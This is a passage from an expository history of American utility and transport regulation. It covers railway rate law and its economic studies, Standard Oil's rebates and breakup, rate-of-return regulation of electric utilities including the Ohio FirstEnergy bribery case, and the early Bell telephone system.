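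The Act also contained a form of structural separation. From May 1908 a railway could not carry across state lines anything it had mined, made or owned, except timber and supplies for its own use. The main targets were the Pennsylvania railways that owned hard-coal mines. These railways competed with independent mines that had to ship on their lines, and they could set freight charges high enough to take those mines' profit. High charges did little harm to a railway's own mines, because the railway was paying itself.

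In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that this clause did not cover a railway that merely held shares in a mining company, so railways could put their mines in a separate company and keep the profits. By 1920, later rulings had extended the clause to cases where the two companies were plainly one business.

Congress also restored the short-haul rule in 1910 by deleting the words about similar circumstances that the Court had relied on. It let the commission suspend a rate increase while investigating it, and required the railway to show that the increase was justified.

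### Whom did the 1887 Act help?

Historians long described the Act as a victory for farmers and merchants over the railways. In the 1960s revisionists argued that it was a victory for the railways. The railways' pools had failed because members cheated with secret rebates. A federal law that banned rebates and made every price public would expose the cheats, even though it also banned the pools.

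Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, used share prices to test whether railways benefited from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Her event study estimated how shares would normally have moved and treated any difference from their actual movement as the market's response to news. Railway shares rose significantly when the Act passed and fell when court decisions in the 1890s weakened the Interstate Commerce Commission. Prager concluded that railways had welcomed regulation as a way to enforce cartel-like agreements.

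Share prices could also have risen because the short-haul rule led railways to raise long-haul prices. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) points out that the rule did not require railways to lower any price. The Wabash railway could have obeyed it by cutting the Gilman price to $39, raising the Peoria price to $65, or moving both to $50. If every railway to New York had raised its long-haul price at the same time, Peoria's shippers would have had no cheaper alternative. A railway could then have gained more at Peoria than it lost at Gilman, without making any agreement with its rivals.

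The study used monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railways and one group of coal companies, which mostly shipped over short distances. After allowing for movements in the wider market and economy, it added up the unexplained gains in two periods: October and November 1886, around the Wabash ruling, and April and May 1887, when the commission began work.

| Group | Unexplained gain over both periods |
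|---|---|
| Coal companies | 15.8% |
| Southern railways | 13.1% |
| Railways in the Chicago to New York cartel | 11.0% |
| Western railways | 4.6% |
| Railways with mostly short-haul business | 4.1% |
| Iowa railways | 2.3% |

A rough calculation puts the total gain to American railways at $461 million. The gain was larger where railways already earned high returns, which the researchers took as a sign of local monopoly. It was no larger for the groups whose cartels kept breaking down, although the revisionist account would predict a larger gain there. Coal companies gained too, so the Act seems to have helped some customers as well as some railways.

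The evidence has weak points. The Wabash ruling also freed railways from state control of interstate rates, so the rise in late 1886 may partly reflect investors' relief at the ruling. In the 1990 version of their study, Gilligan and his co-authors reported that the commission's early rulings on short hauls reversed some of the railways' gains, which counts against their explanation. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder 1985) examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that stock price tests had little ability to detect their effects, because investors usually saw the changes coming.

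The votes in Congress are separate evidence of whose interests the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 served. John Reagan of Texas wanted strict rules, including a ban on pooling, that customers could enforce in court. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois wanted a commission with more discretion, which the railways preferred. The final Act combined the two. *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1989) analyses two votes in the House of Representatives, one between Reagan's and Cullom's bills in July 1886 and one on final passage in January 1887. It tries to predict each member's vote from his district's railway capital, the return on that capital, the value of farmland, and whether the district was a rail centre or lay in the West. It concludes that the Act was a compromise between railways and short-haul shippers.

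Poole and Rosenthal (1993) repeated the analysis in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, adding a score for each member's general political position based on his votes on all kinds of issues. On the choice between Reagan and Cullom, the district's economy alone predicted 81 per cent of votes correctly, the general score alone 92 per cent, and the two together 96 per cent. Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan by 57 to 4. The second vote, on the final bill, is less informative because 83 per cent of members voted yes, so guessing that everyone would do so worked about as well as either model.

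Poole and Rosenthal therefore see the Act as part of a wider conflict between the South and northern business. Their score does not rule out economic motives, since southerners had economic reasons to distrust northern companies on many issues, but it makes it hard to argue that railways simply bought the law.

Regulatory capture also fits the later record badly. Between 1910 and 1917 the commission repeatedly refused to let railways raise their rates while their costs were rising. *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (Mullin 2000) found that several of these refusals caused clear drops in railway share prices. The commission may have helped railways in 1887, but it was hurting them thirty years later, after Congress had given it real power over prices.

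### Standard Oil and the pipelines

The most notorious rebates went to Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company in Cleveland. It could promise a railway full trains every day and asked for a lower price in return. In 1872 it joined a scheme, the South Improvement Company, under which railways would raise the price of shipping oil for everybody and pay part of it back to the members. The members would also collect a payment on every barrel their competitors shipped. Oil producers refused to sell to the group, and Pennsylvania cancelled its charter before it had carried any oil. By then Standard had bought most of the rival refineries in Cleveland, whose owners would have had to pay the higher rates.

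Payments to Standard on competitors' oil reappeared in Ohio in 1885. A local railway charged George Rice, a small refiner, 35 cents a barrel and gave 25 cents of it to Standard, which paid only 10 cents a barrel on its own oil. Standard was refining about 90 per cent of the country's oil by 1880, and how much of that share it owed to rebates is still disputed. It was also an efficient refiner, and its large, regular shipments saved railways money.

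Pipelines soon carried crude oil more cheaply than trains. In 1879 independent producers opened the Tidewater line across the mountains of Pennsylvania to escape Standard's hold on the railways. Standard built its own pipelines to the coast and bought shares in Tidewater. In 1883 the two companies divided the business, and Standard took 88.5 per cent. A producer whose wells connected only to a Standard pipeline usually had to sell the oil to Standard, because the line carried only Standard's oil.

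In 1906 a federal investigation of Standard's transport arrangements came out while the Senate was debating the Hepburn Act. Senators added a clause making interstate oil pipelines common carriers with published rates. Some of the companies argued that they had carried only their own oil and had never offered a public service. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1914, finding that Standard had made itself the carrier of nearly all the oil in the region by forcing producers to sell it their oil before transport.

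The companies still had ways to keep outsiders off their pipelines, such as accepting only very large shipments. The Prairie pipeline, which ran from Kansas and Oklahoma, accepted no shipment smaller than 100,000 barrels. A producer pumping 500 barrels a day would have needed 200 days to fill one, and enough tanks to store the oil. The commission cut the minimum to 10,000 barrels in 1922, sixteen years after the Act.

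Pipeline owners could also keep outsiders out by setting a high price. An outsider who paid it lost money on every barrel, but for a refinery that owned the pipeline, the charge only moved money between two parts of the same business. Congress had tried to solve this problem for coal by stopping railways from carrying their own goods. It left pipelines out of that ban, so their owners could go on competing with the customers they were supposed to serve equally.

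### Thirty-four companies with the same owners

The federal government sued Standard in 1906 under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. In May 1911 the Supreme Court found that Standard had monopolised the oil trade through unreasonable conduct and ordered its breakup. The parent company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had to hand its shares in 33 other companies to its own shareholders, which left 34 separate firms. Some refined oil, some sold it in one region, and some ran pipelines.

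Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every company. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the parent, now owned about a quarter of each company. The companies had separate managers and boards, but their main owners had nothing to gain from a price war between them.

Shares in the new companies rose steeply. Between January and October 1912, Standard Oil of Indiana's went from about $3,500 to $9,500, and New Jersey's from $360 to $595. This was partly because Standard had been secretive, and investors could now see how much some of the pieces earned. Demand for gasoline was also growing as cars became more common. Shares could have risen for these reasons even if the breakup did not make the companies more profitable, but the increase does show that it did not ruin them.

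Customers saw no quick benefit from the breakup of Standard Oil. Gasoline prices rose over the next two years, although demand was growing so fast that they might have risen further without the breakup. In 1917 the Federal Trade Commission, created in 1914, reported that the former Standard companies were still mostly keeping to their old territories, and linked this to their shared owners.

Competition came more from new oilfields than from the breakup. After the discovery of oil at Spindletop, Texas, in 1901, firms such as Gulf and Texaco grew up outside Standard's control, and its share of refining had fallen to about 64 per cent before the Court ruled. The breakup more plausibly led to one gain in refining. The Indiana company's chemists had found a way to get much more gasoline from each barrel, but head office in New York had refused to pay for the equipment. Once independent, the Indiana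 company built the equipment and began production in 1913.

### The government runs the railways

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, freight for Europe jammed the eastern ports. The railways tried to coordinate, but they were used to competing, pooling was still banned, and years of refused rate increases had left them short of money for new equipment. On 28 December 1917 the federal government took over their operation.

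The owners kept their property and received rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, about $900 million a year in all. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the system and left most of the railways' managers in place. He sent freight by the quickest route regardless of who owned the track, and shared out locomotives and cars among the railways. He gave workers a large pay rise and increased freight rates by about a quarter. The extra income did not cover rising costs, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion over 26 months.

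Mullin found that railway shares jumped when the government took over the railways. Investors evidently preferred a guaranteed rent from the government to private operation under a commission that would not raise rates. The takeover showed that the state could run the railways if it had to, which gave it a stronger fallback. But it was expensive, and the state still depended on the companies' managers and workers.

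The railway unions wanted the government to keep the railways. In 1919 their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railways with public bonds and lease them to a corporation. The workers, the managers and the president would each choose five of its fifteen directors, and the workforce and the government would share any surplus. Supporters argued that this would end the conflict between private profit and public service. Opponents objected to the cost of the bonds and feared that workers and managers would vote themselves higher pay at the customers' expense. After the wartime losses, Congress had little interest in public ownership and rejected the plan.

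The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railways to their owners on 1 March under new rules. The commission had to set rates that would let the railways as a group earn about 5.5 per cent on the value of their property. It could set minimum rates as well as maximum ones, and it decided whether a company could build a new line, close an old one, merge or issue shares. It could also approve pools, which the 1887 Act had banned. A railway that earned more than 6 per cent had to give up half of the excess. The commission promptly raised freight rates by 25 to 40 per cent, but in most years of the 1920s the railways still earned less than the target.

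### Deregulation in 1980

By the 1970s trucks and new highways had taken much of the railways' best traffic, and the rules made it hard for railways to respond. According to an article in *Regulation* (1987), a railway that wanted to charge less to customers who were cheaper to serve had to prove the difference in cost to the commission in a trial-like proceeding. Closing a loss-making line could take years. Several large railways in the Northeast went bankrupt, and the government combined them into Conrail, a company under federal control that at first lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

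The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with customers and close unprofitable lines more easily. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and passed its remaining railway duties to a smaller agency, the Surface Transportation Board.

The railways recovered. The government sold its 85 per cent stake in Conrail in 1987 for about $1.6 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Consumer Rail Equity Act*. Average freight rates fell by more than 40 per cent after inflation over the following decades. Scribner's *Slow Train Coming?* (2013), written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, credits deregulation for the recovery and blames a century of severe regulation for bringing the industry close to ruin.

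Deregulation may not deserve all of that credit. Average rates also fall when railways carry more coal and grain over longer distances, because such freight is cheap to move. An early study, *The Costs of Price Regulation*, found that deregulation had neither lowered rates nor won railways much traffic from other kinds of transport, and estimated that the old rules had cost only about $90 million a year. That estimate could not include savings that took decades to build up, such as those from closing lines and running longer trains.

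Mergers also cut the number of the largest railways from about forty in 1980 to six by 2023, and many customers have only one within reach. According to the Cato Institute, such a customer can still challenge a rate, but only if it is more than 180 per cent of the variable cost, the cost that depends on the traffic carried. If a carload adds $1,000 to the railway's costs, a grain shipper in a town like Gilman cannot challenge the price unless it is more than $1,800.

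## Electric utilities in the United States

American railways spent decades in court fighting public control of their prices, but in June 1898 the electricity executive Samuel Insull asked for such control over his own industry. Insull, who had started out as private secretary to the inventor Thomas Edison, was by then president of both the Chicago Edison Company and the industry's trade association, the National Electric Light Association, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Sam Insull* (2018). He told the association's annual convention that each company should have exclusive rights to its territory, and that public bodies should in return set its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit".

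In the extracts printed in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*, Insull argued that competition frightened investors into charging more for capital. For a hypothetical example, a company that has borrowed $10 million pays $800,000 a year in interest at 8 per cent and $500,000 at 5 per cent. If an exclusive franchise brought the lower rate, the company could charge its customers $300,000 a year less and earn just as much.

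### From city franchises to state commissions

Until then companies had needed city franchises to run their wires along the streets, and some cities licensed several companies, hoping they would compete. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) describes how this left companies exposed to officials who threatened to let in a rival unless they were paid a bribe. It also describes how many states let a city set rates on its own once a contract expired, by which time the company had already built its network.

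The companies were also outgrowing the cities. Early power stations used direct current, which lost voltage over short distances. Alternating current could be sent further, so one large station could serve many towns. By 1917 the cheapest stations produced at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about a third of the people in an average state. A company running one would have needed a separate agreement with every town on its lines.

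Massachusetts created a commission with narrow powers in 1887. In 1907 Wisconsin passed a law that other states copied. According to the Cato Institute, the law let the state commission fix rates, control construction and the sale of shares and bonds, and keep out new companies by refusing them a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". The commission could also replace a fixed-term franchise with one that lasted until the city chose to buy the company's assets. This gave investors security and left the city a fallback. Another 22 states adopted commissions between 1911 and 1915.

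### The price formula

American commissions set electricity prices with a formula:

required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

Operating costs include fuel and wages. Depreciation spreads the cost of a power station over the years it lasts. The capital invested, which regulators call the rate base, is what the company has spent on its plant minus the depreciation that customers have already paid. An invented company that sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year might come out like this:

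| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Operating costs, including taxes | $300 million |
| Depreciation | $50 million |
| Allowed return, 9% on $1 billion | $90 million |
| Required revenue | $440 million |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 11 cents |

The company proposes the figures in a hearing called a rate case, usually based on a single year's costs. Consumer groups and large customers can challenge the figures before the commission decides. The price then holds until the next case. If the company cuts its operating costs in the meantime, it keeps the saving, so it has some reason to be efficient.

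The allowed return causes the most argument. Suppose lenders supply half of the company's capital at 6 per cent and shareholders supply the other half. If the commission decides that shareholders should earn 12 per cent, the average return is 9 per cent. The commission can read the interest rate in the loan contracts, but it cannot look up the lowest return that shareholders would accept, so it has to judge between estimates from the company's experts and the customers' experts.

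### What counts as capital invested

The formula also depends on the value assigned to the plant. At a 9 per cent return, every $100 million a company adds to the valuation on paper brings in another $9 million a year. Under the fair-value rule of *Smyth v. Ames*, companies argued for whichever estimate was highest.

When the Federal Power Commission cut the prices of the Hope Natural Gas Company, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, it counted what the company had actually spent, less depreciation, and reached a rate base of about $34 million. Hope argued for $66 million, based largely on what its wells and pipes would cost to replace. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the commission. It held that judges should look at the total effect of a price order, whatever method the regulator used to value the property, and that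 a company challenging an order must show convincingly that its consequences are unjust. Under the ruling, prices are high enough if they cover the company's costs, keep it financially sound and let it raise new capital.

After *Hope*, commissions could set rates from the figures in a company's accounts, which freed them from the circularity of the fair-value rule. They still had to decide what return investors needed.

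### The reward for building

If shareholders in the invented company would have accepted a return of 8 per cent, its capital costs 7 per cent on average, but the formula allows 9. Each extra $100 million the company invests then brings in $9 million a year and costs $7 million, leaving an extra $2 million a year for the owners. This incentive is known as the Averch-Johnson effect, after the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who analysed it in 1962.

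The effect can distort ordinary decisions. If demand on hot afternoons is about to exceed supply, a company could pay customers $4 million a year to use less at those times, or it could build a $100 million power station. The payments count as an operating cost, so the company recovers them but earns nothing extra. The station costs customers more than twice as much, at $9 million a year plus depreciation, but the owners gain $2 million a year. If the commission set the return at 5 per cent, the incentive would reverse, because the company would lose $2 million a year on each $100 million it invested.

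Commissions can refuse to let a company charge customers for an investment that was unreasonable when the company made it, but this can discourage other companies from investing. Lyon and Wilson cite the 1980s, when commissions disallowed part of the cost of some nuclear plants and other owners of nuclear plants in the same states cut their own investment.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, studied four decades of rate cases for all the major American electricity and gas utilities. They estimated the return shareholders required with a standard financial model and found that commissions had allowed one to five percentage points more over the past three decades. Utilities sought new rate cases quickly when the cost of capital rose and waited when it fell. Commissions often rounded the return to a whole number, although a fraction of a point can be worth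 millions of dollars. They approved lower returns in fully litigated cases than in settled ones.

Each additional percentage point in the gap between the allowed return and the cost of equity was associated with 3 to 4 per cent more capital, consistent with Averch and Johnson's argument. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate the total cost to customers at about $7 billion a year (range $3 billion to $11 billion). Most of that was excess return on capital that the companies would have owned anyway, and little came from unnecessary building.

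The size of the overpayment depends on an estimate of the return investors require, which nobody can observe directly, but allowed returns also looked high compared with bond yields and with what British regulators allowed. The evidence that high returns cause extra building is weaker, because it comes mainly from comparing each company with itself over time, and a company that plans to build a lot may fight harder for a high return.

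### Did commissions lower prices?

George Stigler, whose theory of regulation the first section described, and Claire Friedland published the first statistical test of whether state regulation lowered electricity prices in 1962. They compared prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states had no commission, and allowed for income, city population, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. Prices in the regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower. Many economists concluded that regulation had achieved almost nothing.

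The economist Sam Peltzman explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a coding error and the wrong kind of logarithm had shrunk the original estimate of regulation's effect. When he reran the original data, the results implied that regulation had cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The estimate was still too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Even the corrected figure may credit the commissions with prices that were already low before regulation. *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (Jarrell, 1978) found that the first states to regulate were those where companies competed and electricity was already cheap. Prices in those states then fell more slowly than elsewhere. Jarrell concluded that the companies had wanted commissions so they could escape competition.

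Slower price cuts could also have an innocent explanation. If cities had been squeezing the companies' profits, prices had to be high enough for the companies to keep building. Two later studies that Lyon and Wilson discuss give this some support. One found that states short of generating capacity tended to regulate early, and the other found the same for states where companies had already invested heavily.

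Lyon and Wilson used investment to distinguish between the two explanations. A company that had gained influence over its regulator should raise prices, sell less and therefore need fewer power stations, whereas one that the state commission had protected from an overly demanding city should build more. Using census figures for each state at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937, they found that companies built less after state regulation began. They estimated that without it, private companies in the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more capacity in 1937. The figure was 195 per cent for fast-growing California and 2 per cent for New Hampshire.

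Linked towns can share spare capacity, so they can get the same electricity from fewer power stations, but output also grew more slowly. A more serious doubt is whether friendly commissions would have slowed building at all. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that modern utilities build more when regulators are generous. If early utilities behaved the same way, friendly commissions should have led to more building, and the slowdown needs another explanation.

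The early evidence therefore gives little reason to think that state commissions lowered prices below what cities had achieved. None of these studies can show what an unregulated monopoly would have charged, because cities still regulated the companies outside state regulation.

### Holding companies

Insull and his competitors soon used holding companies to grow beyond individual states, as they had grown beyond individual cities. A holding company owns enough voting shares in other companies to control them. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of power stations and wires, three-quarters of it financed with bonds and non-voting shares. Its voting shares are worth $250 million, and a holding company can control it by buying half of them for $125 million. If the holding company is financed in the same proportions, a second holding company can control it for about $16 million. If the second is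 too, an investor can control it, and with it the $1 billion utility, for about $2 million.

A state commission could inspect the utility's accounts but had little power over a parent company in another state. The parent could charge its utilities high prices for engineering and management services, which entered the rate formula as operating costs. If it sold them equipment at a $2 million markup, the markup went into the rate base and earned a return for decades. The Supreme Court left another gap in 1927, when it ruled that a state could not set the price of electricity sold across its border, much as it had ruled on interstate railway journeys in 1886.

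By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about 73 per cent of the private electricity industry. Each layer of a holding-company pyramid had its own debts, so a modest fall in the utilities' earnings could leave nothing for the companies above them. Insull's group, which served towns in about thirty states, collapsed that year. He fled to Greece but later returned for trial, and juries acquitted him.

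In 1928 the Senate had already told the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry, and the inquiry covered the companies' finances and publicity until 1935. Investigators found that the National Electric Light Association and a network of state committees had campaigned against public ownership for years. They had paid professors, supplied newspapers with articles, and surveyed school textbooks to press publishers to change passages critical of the industry. A senior official of the association told colleagues not to worry about the expense, because the public paid it. He was largely right, since under the price formula a utility could try to count publicity as an operating cost.

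The revelations helped pass the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Congress declared a policy of eliminating utility holding companies "as soon as practicable", with some exceptions. The Act made them register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, which could limit each one to a single region. Karst, in *Public Utility Holding Company Act*, describes the clause that opponents called the "death sentence", which gave a holding company five years to show that it served an efficient local function or face dissolution. In 1938 Burns, in *The Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, told the American Bar Association that simplification meant reorganizing the industry geographically as well as removing the intermediate layers of companies. A companion law gave the Federal Power Commission control of wholesale electricity sales between states,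 which closed the regulatory gap of 1927.

The companies fought the Act in the courts for years and lost. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Many complied by giving their own shareholders stock in the utilities, as Standard Oil had done with its subsidiaries in 1911. Common ownership mattered less than it had with Standard Oil, because each utility had its own territory and nobody expected it to compete with the others. Huitt explains in *Natural Gas Regulation Under the Holding Company Act* that the Act's main purpose was to cut the groups down to a size that the states could regulate.

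The Act succeeded on those terms, but supervision faded afterwards. In 1977 GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that the Act potentially covered slightly more than 100 holding-company groups and that only 14 were regulated. The rest were exempt, some of them properly, since the Act had aimed to produce small local groups. But many exempt companies were as large as the regulated ones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had not checked whether old exemptions were still justified. Congress repealed the Act in 2005 and passed the remaining oversight to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, as California Corporate & Securities Law's *The PUHCA, A Long Time Passing* recounts.

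### Public power as a yardstick

A regulator can learn what electricity should cost by producing it. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams on the Tennessee River for flood control, shipping and electricity. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted its prices to serve as a "yardstick" for judging private companies. The Authority charged households 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less after that, while the average American household paid about 5.5 cents. Towns could set up their own distribution networks and buy its power.

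Private companies called the comparison unfair. The Authority paid no federal income tax, had low-cost government financing, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and shipping. In the example of the invented utility, a public body that could finance the same $1 billion at 4 per cent would need $50 million a year less and could charge 9.75 cents instead of 11, from the lower cost of capital alone. A fair yardstick would have to allow for such differences.

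The Authority was also a threat to private utilities. The holding company Commonwealth and Southern fought it in court, lost, and in 1939 sold its main Tennessee utility to the Authority and local towns for about $79 million. Neighbouring private companies cut their prices during the 1930s and sold much more electricity. Prices were falling across the country, so the Authority does not explain the whole drop, but companies had more reason to cut prices when they knew their customers could switch to a public supplier.

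### Bribery in Ohio

FirstEnergy, based in Akron, Ohio, owns three utilities whose prices the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio regulates. An affiliate also owned two ageing nuclear plants that sold power in a competitive market, with no guaranteed return. In 2019 the state legislature passed House Bill 6, which included a $1 billion bailout of the plants. Electricity customers were to pay for it, at 85 cents a month per household.

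FirstEnergy had secretly funded the Ohio politician Larry Householder. According to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*, the money helped him elect allies, become speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, and then get the bill passed. It also paid for a $38 million campaign to keep a repeal vote off the ballot.

FirstEnergy separately paid Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist. Signal Cleveland (2026) reports that the governor appointed him chairman of the state utility commission less than three weeks after the money arrived. As chairman, he helped draft and advance the bill.

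| Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|
| About $60 million | Secret funding for Householder and House Bill 6 |
| $4.3 million | Payment to Randazzo in January 2019 |
| $230 million | Federal penalty in 2021, half of it for help with poorer Ohioans' bills |
| $20 million | Agreement that spared the company prosecution by the state |
| $249 million | Refunds to customers under a 2026 settlement with the state commission |
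| $20 million | Aid for low-income households under the same settlement |

FirstEnergy admitted to federal prosecutors that it had paid Householder and Randazzo in return for official action (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). Householder is serving a 20-year sentence. Randazzo died while facing charges. A jury could not reach a verdict on the former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and the former chief lobbyist, Michael Dowling. One difficulty was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the payment, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). A grand jury indicted Jones and Dowling again in June 2026.

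The state commission had let the utilities collect a special charge from customers between 2017 and 2019 to modernise their local networks. After its own investigation, it found in orders of November 2025 that they had used the money to subsidise the affiliate that ran power plants (PUCO, 2025). A regulated monopoly had supported a competitive business with its captive customers' money, much as railways could use their freight charges to favour their own coal mines. The commission ordered the utilities to pay $250.7 million, but a settlement replaced those orders (News 5 Cleveland, *PUCO approves settlement returning $249 million to FirstEnergy customers*).

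The case only partly fits Stigler's theory, because he wrote about lawful influence, while FirstEnergy committed a crime and hid it. Customers also noticed, which is why the company spent so much to stop a repeal vote. Federal investigators, who did not depend on the legislature or commission that the scheme had corrupted, exposed it. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, before households had paid it. A smaller subsidy for old coal plants in the same law lasted until 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

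### Data centres

Commissions now have to decide who pays for the power stations and lines that AI companies need. The formula normally spreads the cost of new plant over all customers, which works when many of them each need a little more power. A single data centre can need as much investment as a whole class of existing customers. Suppose the invented utility spends $500 million to serve a data centre that never opens. If the plant stays in the rate base, the other customers owe another $45 million a year plus depreciation, or more than a cent on every kilowatt-hour.

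*How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) counts 27 states with bills on large electricity customers pending in early 2026. An Idaho law due to take effect in July 2026 requires any new customer that needs more than 50 megawatts to sign a contract that the state commission approves, pay its full share of the new plant and lines, and put up financial security in case it leaves. A utility has less reason to overbuild if it must first find a customer willing to sign.

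## The Bell telephone system, 1913 to 1996

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century. Its Bell System included local telephone companies, the long-distance lines between them, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, asked for public regulation in return for a monopoly, much as Samuel Insull had for electricity. Governments accepted, but later sued the company in 1949 and 1974 and broke it up in 1984.

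### Competing telephone systems

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies then entered the business, many in small towns that Bell had ignored. *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013) puts Bell's share of American telephones at 95 per cent in 1894 and 49 per cent in 1907. Over the same years the number of telephones grew from about 270,000 to six million.

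Many towns had two telephone systems whose wires did not connect, so a business that wanted to reach everyone had to subscribe to both. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997), a history of this competition, gives the example of Indianapolis, where a business in 1898 paid $72 a year to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a rival arrived, it paid $94 for both systems and could reach 21,000. Merchants still complained about the second telephone, and the independent companies replied that the same merchants were happy to advertise in two newspapers.

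### Vail's offer

Vail became president of AT&T again in 1907 and called for "One System, One Policy, Universal Service" in that year's annual report. By universal service he meant that every subscriber should be able to call every other. The phrase took on its present meaning, an affordable telephone in every home, only in the 1970s.

Vail's argument rested on what economists now call network effects. If two telephone companies have different subscribers and their networks are not connected, customers must pay for both services or be unable to call some people. Vail concluded that one company should run the whole network, and that a public commission should control its prices and service because it would have no competitors.

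A single network does not require a single company, because two companies can connect each other's calls. Vail objected that forced connection would let small rivals profit from a network that AT&T had paid for. California's supreme court struck down an order to connect in 1913, ruling that it amounted to confiscation, while Wisconsin's upheld one in 1916.

Vail meanwhile bought competitors and connected Bell's lines to independents that did not compete with it. More than half of the independents' telephones were in places Bell did not serve, so each noncompeting company that connected to Bell made the rival network less useful.

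### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913 AT&T was fighting lawsuits over prices or competition in almost every state, and the federal government had brought an antitrust case in the Pacific Northwest. AT&T also wanted to buy a large independent network in Ohio, but learned the government would treat the purchase as illegal. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was helping two congressmen draft a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines. Public ownership was an old idea in the industry. Technics History's *One System, Universal Service?* (2018) recounts that the telegraph inventor Samuel Morse had urged the government to buy his patents and charter private companies to build the lines.

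On 19 December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general with three promises, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

| What AT&T promised | What limited the promise |
|---|---|
| To sell its stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company | Western Union had never been a successful rival in long-distance telephone calls |
| To stop buying competing independent companies | The Justice Department soon let Bell and the independents trade territories |
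| To let independents use its long-distance lines | This covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and cost 10 cents a call on top of the normal price. Bell's customers could not call the independent's customers |

In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), the president told his attorney general it was "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered. The independents' trade press called the company's letter a gift from "Santa Claus Bell".

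The long-distance promise changed little, because about 95 per cent of calls went less than 50 miles. Mueller found no sizeable independent that took up the offer. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew by 8 per cent between 1912 and 1913, and by only 3 per cent between 1915 and 1916.

The ban on purchases mattered more because it halted hundreds of negotiations and left competing systems in 1,864 towns and cities. But the Justice Department would approve a merger if each side ended up with about as many telephones as before. In western New York, Bell took Buffalo, where it had nearly three times as many subscribers as its independent rival, and the rival took Rochester and Jamestown. Neither company grew much, but customers in all three cities lost their choice of telephone company. One telegraph company in Buffalo protested that its telephone bill would triple.

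### A year under the Post Office

The federal government took over the telephones on 1 August 1918, seven months after it took over the railways, and gave them back exactly a year later. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who already wanted public ownership, ran them through the Post Office and left the companies' managers in place. He introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone, and in January 1919 he raised long-distance rates by about a fifth. Several states objected that he was overriding their commissions, but the Supreme Court upheld his wartime powers.

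Wages and prices were rising everywhere, so private companies would probably have wanted to raise rates too. But customers blamed the Post Office, and the campaign for public ownership faded. One year of wartime inflation was a poor test of public ownership, but it weakened the threat of nationalisation, which had helped persuade AT&T to settle in 1913. AT&T got its network back with the higher rates in force.

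Federal control also strengthened the case for mergers. City councils wrote to Burleson asking him to combine their competing systems. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, approved. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, the commission granted 271 of 274 requests between 1921 and 1934. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 per cent in 1921 to 83 per cent in 1939, when it also owned 98 per cent of the long-distance wire.

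### The 1934 Act and the local bill

The Interstate Commerce Commission had been responsible for interstate telephone rates since 1910, but it was busy with railways and had little money for the work. A congressional investigator described AT&T as "more powerful and skilled than any State government" it dealt with. The Communications Act of 1934 moved the job to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). State commissions continued to set local rates.

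The FCC obtained a series of cuts in long-distance rates between 1935 and 1945, while local rates often went up. State regulators looked bad by comparison and pressed for long-distance callers to pay more of the cost of the local network.

Suppose a household's phone line costs $20 a month and 4 per cent of its use is for interstate calls (both figures are invented). If regulators split the cost according to use, long-distance prices have to cover 80 cents and local bills $19.20. A formula that regulators adopted in 1970 in effect counted interstate use three times, so long-distance prices would have to cover $2.40 and local bills $17.60.

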